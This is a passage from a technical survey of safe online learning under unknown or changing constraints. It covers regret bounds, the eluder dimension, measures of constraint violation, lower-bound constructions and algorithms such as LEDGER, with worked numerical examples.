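Labels make R_reg larger. Let λ be the smallest slope of the curve that turns constraint values into label probabilities. Sridharan and Yoo show that R_reg can be 4/λ times the oracle's regret in logistic loss, plus

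(16 + 24λ)/λ² · log(4·log(T)/δ).

For the logistic curve above, λ is about 0.2. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the second part alone is about 3,500. A candidate and a prediction can differ by at most 2, so their squared difference is at most 4, and the learner cannot rule out any candidate in about the first 880 rounds.

A steeper curve makes the bound much worse. If the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^(−10g)), the labels are more reliable, but λ falls to about 0.00045 because the curve is almost flat far from the boundary, and the same calculation gives more than 100 million rounds. For an exact label, the curve is a step, λ is zero and there is no guarantee, which agrees with the earlier finding that a safe learner learns nothing from exact labels. For the steep curve, however, the bound is far too pessimistic because it uses the flattest slope everywhere, while a learner that moves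 towards the boundary reaches actions where the slope is 2.5.

### A signal that names one constraint

With m constraints, the signal may be just the index of one of them. In the 2024 version of the paper, the signal is index i with probability proportional to e^(g_i), so it is usually the index of the constraint closest to violation or, if any are violated, the one violated most. A person watching a robot might give this kind of feedback by saying which of several safety rules worries them most.

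Sridharan and Yoo say that logistic regression can handle this signal too. That seems too optimistic, because the probability of each index depends only on differences between the constraint values. If two constraints have values −0.5 and −0.3, the signal is the index of the second with probability 0.55. The probability is the same if the values are −0.1 and 0.1, although the action is now unsafe. More data may not help, because when all the constraints are linear, adding the same vector to every coefficient vector leaves the probabilities unchanged at every action. With a single constraint, the index is always 1, whether or not the action is safe.

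The 2025 version measures danger by the absolute value of each g_i, which must stay below a limit b, and uses probabilities proportional to e^(|g_i|). This removes only some of the ambiguity. In one dimension, for example, constraints with slopes 0.1 and 0.3 produce the same signals as constraints with slopes 0.6 and 0.8. The paper's conversion from logistic loss to R_reg requires a curvature condition that rules out such ambiguity, and the index signal does not meet it.

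The 2024 signal would need only a small change to fix this problem: the observer could also answer "none", with a fixed weight of 1 alongside the weights e^(g_i). The learner could then infer the overall level of the g_i from how often the observer answers "none". With one constraint, the modified signal is exactly the logistic label.

### Width and the eluder dimension

The width of an action, W_t(x), is the largest difference between the values that two remaining candidates assign to it. In the running example, where a lies between 1 and 4, the width at x = 0.25 is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. An optimistic action is safe under at least one candidate, and the true value can exceed that candidate's value by at most the width, so the width limits how far the action can violate the constraint. The width also limits how much the learner can find out by playing the action.

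To bound regret, Sridharan and Yoo need to bound the sum of the widths of the played actions. The elliptical potential lemma gives such a bound for linear constraints. For general classes, they use the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it informally as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points that a learner must observe to estimate the function accurately everywhere else.

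The exact definition starts from a notion of dependence. An action x is ε-dependent on x_1, …, x_n if every two candidates with

√(Σ (g′(x_i) − g″(x_i))²) ≤ ε

also differ by at most ε at x. The eluder dimension at scale ε, written D(ε), is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ > ε, no action is ε′-dependent on the ones before it.

For linear functions in two dimensions, the value at (1, 0) gives no information about the value at (0, 1), so the second action is independent of the first. Once the learner knows both values to within ε in the sense above, it knows the value at every action of length 1 to within ε. The dimension is still larger than two, because a sequence can begin with very short actions that reveal little.

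In the running example, two candidate slopes differ by at most 3, and an action is independent of the earlier actions only if its square exceeds the sum of their squares. The squares must therefore roughly double with each action from the third on. The longest such sequence has 18 actions for ε = 0.01 and 25 for ε = 0.001. The eluder dimension of linear functions in d dimensions is of order d·log(1/ε).

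Other classes can have a much larger eluder dimension. Suppose there are 1,000 ordered actions, and each candidate switches from one value to another at a different point in the order. Neighbouring candidates differ at only one action, so the values at the other 999 cannot distinguish them. The eluder dimension is about 1,000, although the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is only about 7.

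A counting argument connects the eluder dimension to the widths. If W_t(x_t) exceeds ε, two remaining candidates differ by more than ε at x_t. Both are close to the oracle's predictions, so their squared differences over all earlier rounds add up to at most 4R_reg. Each separate group of earlier actions on which x_t is ε-dependent contributes more than ε² to that sum, so there are fewer than 4R_reg/ε² such groups. But a long list of wide actions would force one of them to depend on many groups, since no group of successively independent actions can have more than D(ε) members. The width can therefore exceed ε in at most

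(4R_reg/ε² + 1)·D(ε)

rounds. Adding up over all scales, Sridharan and Yoo bound the total width by αT + 20·R_reg·D(α)/α for any positive α.

### Trading loss for information

Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. The learner computes the version space and the pessimistic and optimistic sets.
2. An online learning oracle, which minimises regret without regard to the unknown constraint, suggests a distribution q over the optimistic set.
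3. A mapping converts q into a distribution p over the pessimistic set.
4. The learner plays an action drawn from p, observes the loss function and the signal, and updates both oracles.

Scaling a suggested action towards a safe one, as ROFUL and OSOCO do, is one possible mapping. To judge mappings in general, Sridharan and Yoo define

V_κ = min_p max_ℓ {E_p[ℓ(x)] − E_q[ℓ(x)]} − κ·E_p[W_t(x)],

where p ranges over distributions on the pessimistic set and ℓ over possible losses. The first part is the extra loss from playing p instead of q, and the second is a credit for information. The number κ sets how much extra loss the learner accepts per unit of width.

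In the first round of the running example, the oracle might return x = 1, the best action in the optimistic set. The learner plays 0.25 instead and loses an extra 0.75. The width at 0.25 is also 0.75, so V_κ is zero for κ = 1. After the hundred readings that narrowed a to between 1.92 and 2.08, the learner plays 0.481 instead of 0.521. The extra loss is 0.040 and the width is 0.077, so V_κ is about −0.037. The ratio of extra loss to width is one divided by the smallest value of a still possible, which never exceeds 1, so κ = 1 is enough in every round.

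The regret in each round is the extra loss of the played action over the suggested one, plus the extra loss of the suggested action over the best safe one. The first part is at most V_κ + κ·W_t on average. Summing over rounds, with probability at least 1 − 3δ every action is safe and

R_T ≤ Σ V_κ + κ·(αT + 20·R_reg·D(α)/α) + R_learn + √(2T·log(1/δ)),

where R_learn bounds the regret of the online learning oracle.

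| Term | Where it comes from | Effect of a more precise signal |
|---|---|---|
| R_reg | estimating g from the signals | smaller |
| D(α) | the class of candidate constraints | none |
| R_learn | the adversary's losses | none |
| Σ V_κ | replacing suggested actions with certified ones | none once g is known on the certified set |
| √(2T·log(1/δ)) | random choice of actions | none |

If κ is at least κ*, the largest possible ratio of extra loss to width, V_κ is never positive, so its sum can be dropped. With the best α, the second term is roughly 2κ*·√(20·R_reg·D(α)·T), which is of order √T when R_reg and D(α) grow only logarithmically.

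The constants are again large. Even if R_reg were 1, this term would be about 2,800 for the running example over 10,000 rounds, more than the 2,500 lost by a learner that stays at 0.25. Over a million rounds, the term would be about 36,000, while that learner would lose 250,000.

The learner usually doesn't know the best κ in advance. In the 2024 version, it runs a bandit algorithm over powers of two up to √T. In the 2025 version, it starts each round at κ = √T and keeps halving κ as long as V_κ stays negative, so κ ends up below 2κ*. The learner may do much better in easy rounds.

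### Finite actions

With finitely many actions, the mapping can play the certified action with the greatest width until the pessimistic and optimistic sets coincide. The 2024 version required the strong assumption that any two candidates differ by at least some Δ₀ at an action in the initial safe set. The 2025 version assumes only that, while the two sets differ, some certified action has width at least Δ₀. This gives κ* ≤ 2/Δ₀.

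For example, suppose the only actions are 0.25 and 0.5, and a is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with true value 2. The learner cannot certify 0.5 until it has ruled out a = 3 and a = 4. As long as either remains, the width at 0.25 is at least 0.25, so we can take Δ₀ = 0.25. The eluder dimension of four functions is at most 3, so the counting bound limits exploration to (4R_reg/Δ₀² + 1)·3 rounds. Learning the constraint therefore adds regret that grows only as fast as R_reg, which is much slower than √T.

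If a can take any value from 1 to 4, no positive Δ₀ works. A value of a just above 2 would make 0.5 unsafe but barely change the constraint value at 0.25.

### Linear constraints and link functions

For a linear constraint fᵀx ≤ b, Sridharan and Yoo assume that every action of length at most b is safe, which implies that f has length at most 1. With the scaling mapping, κ* is at most D_ℓ·D_a/b, where D_ℓ bounds how steeply the loss can change and D_a bounds the length of actions. R_reg and the eluder dimension are both of order d, up to logarithms, so the square root of their product contributes a factor of d. The regret is therefore of order (d/b)·√T, up to logarithms.

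When the losses are linear, Sridharan and Yoo handle the non-convex optimistic set by running gradient descent on its convex hull. The learner writes the resulting point as a weighted average of at most d + 1 optimistic actions and picks one of them at random, with the weights as probabilities. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if gradient descent arrives at the midpoint of (0.521, 0) and (0, 0.625), the learner chooses each action with probability one half and scales the chosen action into the pessimistic set. Before scaling, the expected loss equals the loss at the midpoint.

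With m linear constraints and a noisy value for each, the bound grows to (md/b)·√T. The factor m is probably avoidable, because the learner takes all m readings at the same action and so reduces its uncertainty about all the constraints at once. OSOCO's bound for the same signal has no factor of m outside the logarithms.

Generalised linear constraints have the form σ(fᵀx − b) ≤ 0, where σ is a known increasing link function with σ(0) = 0. This link is part of the constraint, unlike the curve that produces label probabilities. Let c and C be the smallest and largest slopes of σ, and let r = C/c. The 2024 version proves κ* ≤ r·D_ℓ·D_a/(bc), and the 2025 version removes the factor r. The factor is unnecessary because σ does not change the sign of the constraint value, so the pessimistic and optimistic sets and the extra loss from scaling stay the same. Only the width changes, and it shrinks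 by at most a factor of c.

The steepest slope still affects the regret bound through the eluder dimension. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), following Russo and Van Roy, bounds this dimension for generalised linear functions, and its bound is about r² times the linear one. The regret bound scales with the square root of the dimension, so it grows by a factor of about r. For σ = tanh on the interval from −1 to 1, the slopes run from 0.42 to 1, so r and 1/c are both about 2.4. Ignoring any change in R_reg, the link multiplies the 2024 bound by about 13.5 and the 2025 bound by about 5.7.

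### When the safe set cannot grow

A small eluder dimension and two good oracles do not guarantee that safe learning is possible. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the constraint is fᵀx ≤ 0, f can be any vector of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is zero. Every candidate f gives the value 0 at that action, so the learner learns nothing about f and never certifies another action as safe.

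In one dimension, let the actions run from −1 to 1, the loss be −x, and the true f be −1. All positive actions are safe and the best one is 1, but the learner must stay at 0, so its regret is T. At 0, an exact value would be useless, as would a noisy value or a label.

The general result concerns a set P* of actions with three properties:

- Every action in P* is safe.
- For every action outside P*, some candidate agrees with g on all of P* but makes that action unsafe.
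- Every action in P* has a loss at least c* above that of the best safe action.

A learner that starts with P* can at most learn g exactly on P*, which does not let it certify any other action, so its regret is at least c*·T. Sridharan and Yoo prove that a set like P* must exist if, for some κ, the average of V_κ stays above zero in the limit. In the proof, the learner keeps playing the widest certified action. A finite eluder dimension forces these widths to zero, so the learner eventually knows g on every action it can ever certify. If V_κ remains positive on average, none of those actions is good enough.

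In such a problem, more precise readings at safe actions cannot lower the regret below c*·T. This conclusion applies only to signals that depend on the constraint *value*. In the example with zero, the gradient at x = 0 is f itself, so the learner would solve the problem by seeing it once. This fits the earlier results for exact gradients, where the learner could start on the boundary.

Even with gradients, a learner may not be able to reach the best safe action. Suppose the actions that are safe under g run from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 1, while another candidate constraint agrees with g up to 0.45 and is unsafe from there on. A learner that starts in the lower region sees the same values and gradients under both candidates, so it cannot certify that the upper region is safe. With loss −x, staying in the lower region leaves it at least 0.7 worse than the best safe action in every round.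 This is the gap that SafeOpt could not cross, and no local signal from the lower region would help. The learner would need a stronger assumption about g, a starting action in the upper region, or permission to try actions it cannot certify as safe.

In the linear case, any positive slack b lets the learner move away from zero, since it can then take a small step in every direction and obtain information. The bound, of order (d/b)·√T, grows as the slack shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below the trivial bound T only after (d/b)² rounds, which is 10,000 for d = 1 and b = 0.01.

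The difficulty also disappears if the learner may violate the constraint, because it can then play the oracle's suggestions without any mapping. Its regret is at most R_learn, and the sum of its constraint values is at most the total width. Neither bound includes V_κ. Sridharan and Yoo state the constraint bound for the plain sum, in which safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Their proof bounds the constraint value in each round by a nonnegative width, so the same bound also holds for the hard violation.

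### How far the theory can be used

The lower bound is asymptotic, and it applies to problems with a fixed loss that the learner knows, no contexts, and unsafe actions whose loss exactly equals that of the best safe action. Together with the upper bound, it mainly settles whether sublinear regret is possible, and it is little help in determining rates. If Σ V_κ grew like T^0.9, for example, the upper bound would allow regret of that order, but the lower bound would not show that any such regret was necessary. It also cannot explain the difference between √T and T^(2/3).

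For general losses and action sets, Sridharan and Yoo's upper bound relies on an online learning oracle that they prove exists by a minimax argument but do not construct. The best mapping is the solution of a two-player game, which they say can be solved only inefficiently. They give a complete explicit algorithm for linear losses with linear constraints. Even in that case, finding the best point of the convex hull for a linear loss is as hard as searching the non-convex optimistic set, so ROFUL's computational problem remains.

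The 2025 version also compares the learner with the best safe *policy*, a rule that chooses an action for each context, whereas the 2024 version used a single action that had to be safe in every context. Another addition is a learner that sees one number for several linear constraints together. The paper shows that scaling still gives κ* ≤ D_ℓ·D_a/b in this case, but it does not bound the eluder dimension of this class, so the result does not yet give a rate.

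The learner must also see the whole loss function. The online learning oracle requires the losses its suggestions would have incurred, but the learner often plays a different action, so the loss at the played action alone would not be enough. The 2024 version leaves to future work the case where the learner sees only that loss.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study a learner that sees only a noisy reward and a noisy cost for each action it plays. The learner doesn't need to see the full loss because rewards follow a fixed unknown function, which it estimates as it does the constraint. For linear functions, they prove regret of order (1 + (reward gap)/slack)·d√T with every action safe, where the reward gap is the maximum possible reward minus the known safe action's reward. For nonlinear functions, their bound again depends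 on the eluder dimension, but it holds only under the expected-cost constraint described earlier.

Under that weaker constraint, the non-expandable set is no longer an obstacle. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.25, and a known action costs 0. In the first round, the learner may play any action with probability 0.25 and the known action otherwise, because the expected cost cannot exceed 0.25. It can therefore try actions on the far side of a dangerous gap and learn from the results. The safety guarantee is weaker, but the learner observes the same signal as before.

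*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) obtains regret of order √T without an eluder term for the same kind of constraint. Its analysis measures a class by how many functions are needed to approximate every member closely. The gain is large for reward classes like the 1,000 switching functions above, but smaller for costs, because the paper requires every weighted average of two candidate cost functions to be a candidate too. It proves that this requirement and a small approximation count together already keep the eluder dimension small. It also constructs a class without this averaging property in which a small count does not guarantee sublinear regret.

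## Exact and noisy feedback when the constraint changes, 2009 to 2026

The safe methods described so far mostly learn a constraint that stays the same. When the constraint can change every round, even exact readings rarely guarantee that the next action is safe, so most work bounds the total violation instead. These bounds depend on the feedback, how violations are summed, and which action regret is measured against.

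### Three measures of violation

Let v_t = g_t(x_t) be the constraint value in round t, where g_t is that round's constraint function.

- **Hard violation** is the sum of the positive values, so safe rounds offset nothing.
- **Terminal violation** is the sum of all the values, or zero if that sum is negative.
- **Budget violation** is the largest sum over any interval of consecutive rounds, or zero if all such sums are negative.

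Aggarwal compares the three measures on the sequence −1, +1, −1, +1, …. If T is even, the terminal violation is 0, the budget violation is 1 and the hard violation is T/2. If all the −1s came first, the terminal violation would still be 0, but the budget violation would rise to T/2, because an early surplus does not offset later overspending in that measure. Terminal violation never exceeds budget violation, which never exceeds hard violation.

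Budget violation is the size of the reserve that a learner needs. Suppose a battery starts full, covers all overspending, and recharges up to its capacity when the learner underspends. Its shortfall after round t is the previous shortfall plus v_t, or zero if that is negative. The largest shortfall equals the budget violation, so a battery with capacity 1 is enough for the alternating sequence. For drug doses, hard violation is the better measure, since a mild dose for one patient does not make up for an overdose in another. (Papers on exact feedback often call hard violation "cumulative constraint violation", a name Aggarwal uses for terminal violation.)

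### Which benchmark is attainable

A natural benchmark is the best fixed action whose constraint values average at most zero. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that a learner cannot in general match this kind of benchmark while also satisfying the constraint.

For example, let actions lie between 0 and 1. In the first half of the game, the loss is −x and the constraint value is x. In the second half, the loss is zero and the constraint value is the same for every action, either −1 or 0 throughout. If it is −1, the fixed action 1 has a total constraint value of zero, so it is a valid benchmark. If it is 0, only the action 0 is valid.

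During the first half, the learner cannot tell which case it is in. If its average action is x̄, its regret is (1 − x̄)T/2 in the first case and its terminal violation is x̄T/2 in the second. These add up to T/2, so at least one of them is T/4 or more, even with exact feedback.

Later work on arbitrarily changing constraints therefore usually compares the learner only with fixed actions that are safe in *every* round, and assumes that at least one exists. In the example, only action 0 is safe in every round, so a learner that always plays it has no regret and no violation.

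### Exact feedback: from T^(3/4) to √T

In *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) allowed violations of a fixed, known constraint because projecting every action onto the safe set took a lot of computation. They obtained regret of order √T and terminal violation of order T^(3/4). A variant with a slightly tightened constraint had no terminal violation, but its regret was of order T^(3/4).

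For changing constraints revealed after each round, Guo and colleagues reached regret of order √T and hard violation of order T^(3/4) in 2022. Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, reduced the hard violation to order √T·log T. Their learner keeps a running total Q_t of its hard violation and takes gradient steps on the combined loss

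f_t(x) + Φ′(Q_t)·[g_t(x)]₊, where Φ(q) = e^(λq).

The more the learner has violated the constraint, the more heavily the combined loss penalises further violation. The proof is short. Since Φ is convex, it rises by at most Φ′(Q_t)·[v_t]₊ in round t. The benchmark action is always safe and so never pays the penalty. The regret on the combined losses is therefore at least the ordinary regret plus the total rise in Φ. Gradient descent with adaptive step sizes keeps the regret on the combined losses below c√T·(1 + Φ′(Q_T)) for some constant c, which gives

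R_T + e^(λQ_T) − 1 ≤ c√T·(1 + λe^(λQ_T)).

With λ = 1/(2c√T), the last term on the right is half of e^(λQ_T), so

R_T + ½e^(λQ_T) ≤ c√T + 1.

Regret is thus of order √T. It also cannot fall below a constant times −T, so e^(λQ_T) is at most of order T. Q_T is therefore at most of order (log T)/λ, which is √T·log T.

A learner can use the geometry of the safe sets, even though its violation bound must hold however the constraints change. Vaze and Sinha (2025) proposed an algorithm that takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then projects onto the set of actions that have been safe in every round so far. This set can only shrink. In *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) proved that the algorithm's hard violation in two dimensions is only of order T^(1/3).

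Suppose a new constraint makes the current action unsafe, and the learner has to move a distance p to get back into the set. The violation is at most proportional to p. Let w be the width of the old set along the line where the new constraint cuts it. The cut removes an area of at least pw/2. If w is at least p, it also shortens the perimeter by at least p²/(2w), and the product of the two reductions is at least p³/4. The set has only a finite area and perimeter to lose. If T equal cuts used them up, p³ would be at most of order 1/T², and the total distance T·p would be of order T^(1/3). Unequal cuts cannot do better. (Cuts with w below p shorten the perimeter by at least p/2, so they add only a constant in total.)

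In higher dimensions, Sarkar and Sinha proved in 2026 that the same algorithm has hard violation of order √T. Balasundaram and colleagues had conjectured that the violation in two dimensions does not grow with T. A few months later, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) disproved this with a lower bound of order T^((d−1)/(2d)) in d dimensions, which is T^(1/4) in two. In their construction, the losses move the learner around a series of shrinking circles, and each new constraint cuts off only the learner's current point. There are about √T circles with T^(1/4) such points each, and each cut causes a violation of about 1/√T.

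This lower bound applies only to that algorithm. The general lower bound on violation that Balasundaram and colleagues cite grows with the dimension but not with T, so a better algorithm might exist. A learner that accepts more regret can already have less violation. For example, the algorithm in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) has regret of order T^(3/4) and hard violation of order T^(1/4) in a fixed dimension d, ignoring logarithms, but its computation per round grows as T^d.

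Several of these methods need to know T in advance. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) removes this requirement from Sinha and Vaze's approach, as does *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026). The 2026 paper also treats constraints that the environment draws from a fixed distribution and then reveals exactly. In that setting, the benchmark has to be safe only on average. Earlier methods relied on an action with positive average slack, or a related condition, and their violation bounds could grow as the slack shrank. Yu, Lee and Lee's method needs no such action because it subtracts a small, adaptive amount from the running total of constraint values in each round.

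### Zero violation under slow change

A learner can avoid all violations if the constraint changes slowly enough. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) assumes that each action's constraint value changes by at most a known δ between rounds, and that the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round. The first action must be safe, and in every round, some action must have at least a fixed amount of slack.

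Their simplest algorithm minimises the last round's loss f_{t−1} subject to g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0. Since the constraint value rises by at most δ before the next round, the resulting action is still safe when the learner plays it. A version that needs less computation instead minimises f_{t−1} + λg_{t−1} and adjusts the multiplier λ by gradient steps.

Suppose the constraint in the running example is 2x − 1 + s_t, where the shift s_t moves by at most 0.01 per round. The learner then plays 0.005 below the last boundary. It loses about 0.005 per round on average, or 50 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a learner that always knows the current boundary.

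For strongly convex losses, the simplest algorithm's regret is of order √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f bounds the total change in the losses and V_g = δT that in the constraints. Here the benchmark is the best safe action of each round, which is harder to match than a fixed action. The bound grows in proportion to T unless δ shrinks as the horizon gets longer. If the constraint can jump, the method's guarantee is lost. (ROGD can also follow a changing constraint without violations if the safe set only grows.)

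### Noisy readings and hard violation

Aggarwal replaces the exact signals with noisy ones. After each action, the learner receives estimates of the loss gradient, the constraint gradient and the constraint value at that action. Each estimate is correct on average and has bounded variance, but the learner may not know the noise distribution. In this setting, no algorithm can make both regret and hard violation grow more slowly than T.

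The proof formalizes the earlier comparison between a noisy reading and a shifting constraint. Actions lie between 0 and 1, the loss is −x, and θ is the smaller of the noise level σ and ½. In world A, the constraint is always x − ½ ≤ 0, and each reading is off by +θ or −θ with equal probability. In world B, the readings are exact, but the constraint is x − ½ + θ ≤ 0 or x − ½ − θ ≤ 0 with equal probability.

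The readings and gradients look the same in both worlds, so the learner's actions have the same distribution in both. The table shows how badly some of these actions do per round when θ = 0.1, with regret in world A measured against the action 0.5.

| Action | Regret in world A | Expected hard violation in world B | Regret plus twice the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
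| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

To see that the last column never falls below θ, let y = x − ½. The regret is −y, and the expected violation is ½[y + θ]₊ + ½[y − θ]₊. Then

−y + [y + θ]₊ + [y − θ]₊ = max(θ, |y|) ≥ θ.

For y below −θ, both brackets are zero and the left-hand side is −y. Between −θ and θ, only the first bracket is positive and the left-hand side is θ. Above θ, both are positive and the left-hand side is y. The left-hand side is therefore at least θ in all three cases. Over T rounds, the expected regret in A plus twice the expected hard violation in B is at least θT, so either the expected regret or the expected violation must be at least θT/3. With θ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 333.

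This proof works only if the noise differs between the worlds. A learner that knows the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ can detect shifts in the constraint, because they make the readings more variable than noise alone would. But it detects small shifts slowly. With σ = 0.1, shifts of ±0.01 raise the variance of the readings from 0.01 to 0.0101, while an estimate of that variance from 10,000 readings has a standard error of about 0.00014, more than the increase itself. With these shifts, a learner that stays at 0.5 has an expected hard violation of 0.005 per round.

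In general, shifts of about σ·T^(−1/4) can stay hidden for T rounds, which leads to a lower bound of order T^(3/4). Aggarwal obtains stronger bounds by comparing two distributions of shifts that have the same mean, the same variance and several further moments in common, but different largest values. Only the largest value determines which actions are always safe, and Gaussian noise blurs exactly this feature. Two distributions with three moments in common give a bound of order T^(7/8), and matching more moments brings the exponent as close to 1 as desired. The final bound is of order

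min(σ, 1)·T·(log log T / log T)².

This lower bound rules out a rate such as T^0.99 for both regret and hard violation, but not every rate below T. Its constants are small, so for σ = 1 and a million rounds, even the best choice of matched moments guarantees only that regret or hard violation is at least about 220. That is a weak indication of how hard a problem of that length is.

### The price of a smaller budget violation

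Budget violation is easier to control than hard violation. A learner that always plays 0.5 in world B with θ = 0.1 has an expected hard violation of 500 over 10,000 rounds, but its budget violation averages about 12 because most of the shifts cancel.

Even so, noise forces a trade-off between budget violation and regret. Aggarwal derives it from the earlier pair of fixed constraints, ρ(x − 1) ≤ 0 and ρx ≤ 0, whose best safe actions are 1 and 0. Subtracting the known quantity ρx_t from each reading leaves Gaussian values, and the learner has to tell whether their mean is −ρ, as under the first constraint, or 0, as under the second.

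Let Z be the average of 1 − x_t over the run. Under the first constraint, the expected regret R is T times the mean of Z. Under the second, every action above 0 violates the budget, so the expected budget violation is ρT times the mean of 1 − Z.

Suppose the learner guarantees an expected budget violation of at most B, where B is no more than T/2, and set ρ = 2B/T. Under the second constraint, the mean of Z must then be at least ½. A change of probability measure and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality relate this to the mean under the first constraint:

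½ ≤ e^(Tρ²/(2σ²))·√(R/T).

Squaring and substituting for ρ gives

R ≥ (T/4)·e^(−4B²/(σ²T)).

For σ = 1 and B = √T, the exponent is −4, so regret is at least T·e^(−4)/4, or about 0.0046T. A learner that keeps its budget violation to √T in every such problem therefore has regret proportional to T in some of them. The bound exceeds √T only after about 48,000 rounds. The table gives the bound for σ = 1 and a million rounds.

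| Largest expected budget violation allowed | Regret that some problem forces |
|---|---|
| 500 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,175 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 31 |

In the second row, ρ is 0.002. The average of a million readings has a standard error of 0.001, so the two means are only two standard errors apart at the end of the game. Conversely, the inequality implies that regret of order √T requires a budget violation of at least order σ√(T log T). The logarithm adds little in this example, where reducing regret from 4,600 to 1,000 requires only 17.5 percent more budget violation.

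In these constructions, noise hides the constraint's constant term. A better gradient signal would not help, because the learner already has exact gradients, and the bounds for Gaussian noise still hold if it also knows that the action 0 is safe and can ask for the gradient anywhere else. Exact values would remove the obstacle, because a single exact reading at any action distinguishes ρ(x − 1) from ρx, and a learner that knew its readings were exact would recognise the shifts in world B as real.

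### LEDGER's running balance

Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, reaches the best possible order in T. It keeps a balance Q of the overspending it has observed, starting at zero. Each round goes as follows.

1. Compute the weight w_t = α(e^(αQ) − 1) from the current balance, where α is of order √(log T / T).
2. Play x_t and receive the three noisy estimates.
3. Step against the estimated loss gradient plus w_t times the estimated constraint gradient, and project onto the known action set.
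4. Add the constraint reading to Q, subtract a small regularising amount r_t, and reset Q to zero if it is negative.

Sinha and Vaze's running total would not work with such readings, because it adds up only the positive parts. When the true constraint value is zero, noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives a positive part of about 0.04 on average. After 10,000 such rounds, the learner would have recorded a total violation of about 400 when there was none. In LEDGER's signed balance, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Computing the weight before the new reading arrives also matters, because the errors in the value and the gradient may be correlated.

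The reset prevents an early surplus from offsetting later overuse, as in the battery example. The weight is the slope of the potential e^(αQ) − αQ − 1. This slope is zero at Q = 0, so resets have only a second-order effect in the proof. LEDGER also clips each reading at ±1/α before adding it, so that a rare extreme error cannot make the exponential extremely large.

The proof resembles the one for exact feedback. The potential rises by roughly w_t·v_t on average, and the gradient steps bound the regret plus the sum of these terms. Adding the two inequalities cancels the sums. The amount r_t, which LEDGER adapts from Yu and colleagues, offsets the extra regret caused by large weights, so α can be larger than the λ of order 1/√T that Sinha and Vaze use. The remaining terms are of order √T + α²T, and α²T is only of order log T.

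Expected regret is therefore of order √T, without a logarithmic factor. The balance stays at order (log T)/α, which is √(T log T), and the expected budget violation has the same order. LEDGER does not require an action with positive slack. The gradients it receives are noisy, but the noise evidently does not worsen the rate either.

The constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. With σ = 1, gradients of length at most 1, actions between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, the theorem bounds regret by about 4,400 and budget violation by about 130,000. For that level of regret, the lower bound on budget violation is only about 1,000.

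### How other methods stay safe with noisy values

These lower bounds are consistent with OSOCO, which keeps every action safe with high probability despite noisy readings. OSOCO assumes that the constraint is fixed and that the learner knows an action with positive slack, while Aggarwal assumes neither.

The problem with hard violation disappears when the constraint is fixed. All the randomness in the readings is then noise, so the learner can average it away without checking whether the constraint has changed.

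Fixing the constraint does not remove the trade-off for budget violation, since both constraints in that proof are fixed. The relevant difference from OSOCO is the slack. Under ρx ≤ 0, the only safe action, 0, lies exactly on the boundary, while OSOCO's learner starts from an action with positive slack and knows the constraint values there. In Aggarwal's example, the value at 0 is −ρ under one constraint and 0 under the other, so knowing it would let the learner identify the constraint before the first round.

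Hamoud and colleagues allow the constraint to change but require exact observations and some positive slack in every round. If the observations were noisy, the tightening by δ would no longer be enough, because the last round's constraint value would be uncertain.

### Seeing every action or only the one played

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study constraints that fall between a fixed distribution and arbitrary change. Their learner chooses among K actions and may randomise. The losses can change arbitrarily. The environment draws each round's constraint values from a distribution whose mean may also change. The corruption C measures this change as the total distance, over all rounds and actions, between these means and the fixed set of means closest to them, so C is zero if the means never change. With several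 constraints, C is the largest such total.

With full feedback, the learner sees the loss and constraint value of every action after each round. Its regret and violation bounds are then both of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors, even though it does not know C. With bandit feedback on the constraints, it sees only the constraint value of the action it played. The violation bound keeps the same order in T and C, but the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T.

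The difference comes from how quickly the learner can recover from misleading early readings. Suppose an action's mean constraint value is −0.1, except in the first 400 rounds, when an adversary raises it to 1. With full feedback, the average reading after 10,000 rounds is about −0.056, so the action looks safe again. With bandit feedback, a learner that plays the action in those 400 rounds and then drops it still has an average reading of about 1.

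Corruption totaling C can distort an average of n readings by about C/n. With full feedback, every action gains a reading in every round, but with bandit feedback only the action the learner plays does. Changing losses may then keep the learner away from the actions that the benchmark uses.

The bandit algorithm therefore starts by playing every action about T^β times, for a chosen β between 0 and 1. For fixed K, this gives regret of order √T + T^β + C·T^(1−β) and violation of order √T + T^β + C. With a million rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, β = ½ gives a regret of about 100,000 and a violation of about 2,000. Choosing β = ⅔ lowers the regret to about 20,000 but raises the violation to about 11,000. With full feedback, regret and violation would both be about 1,100.

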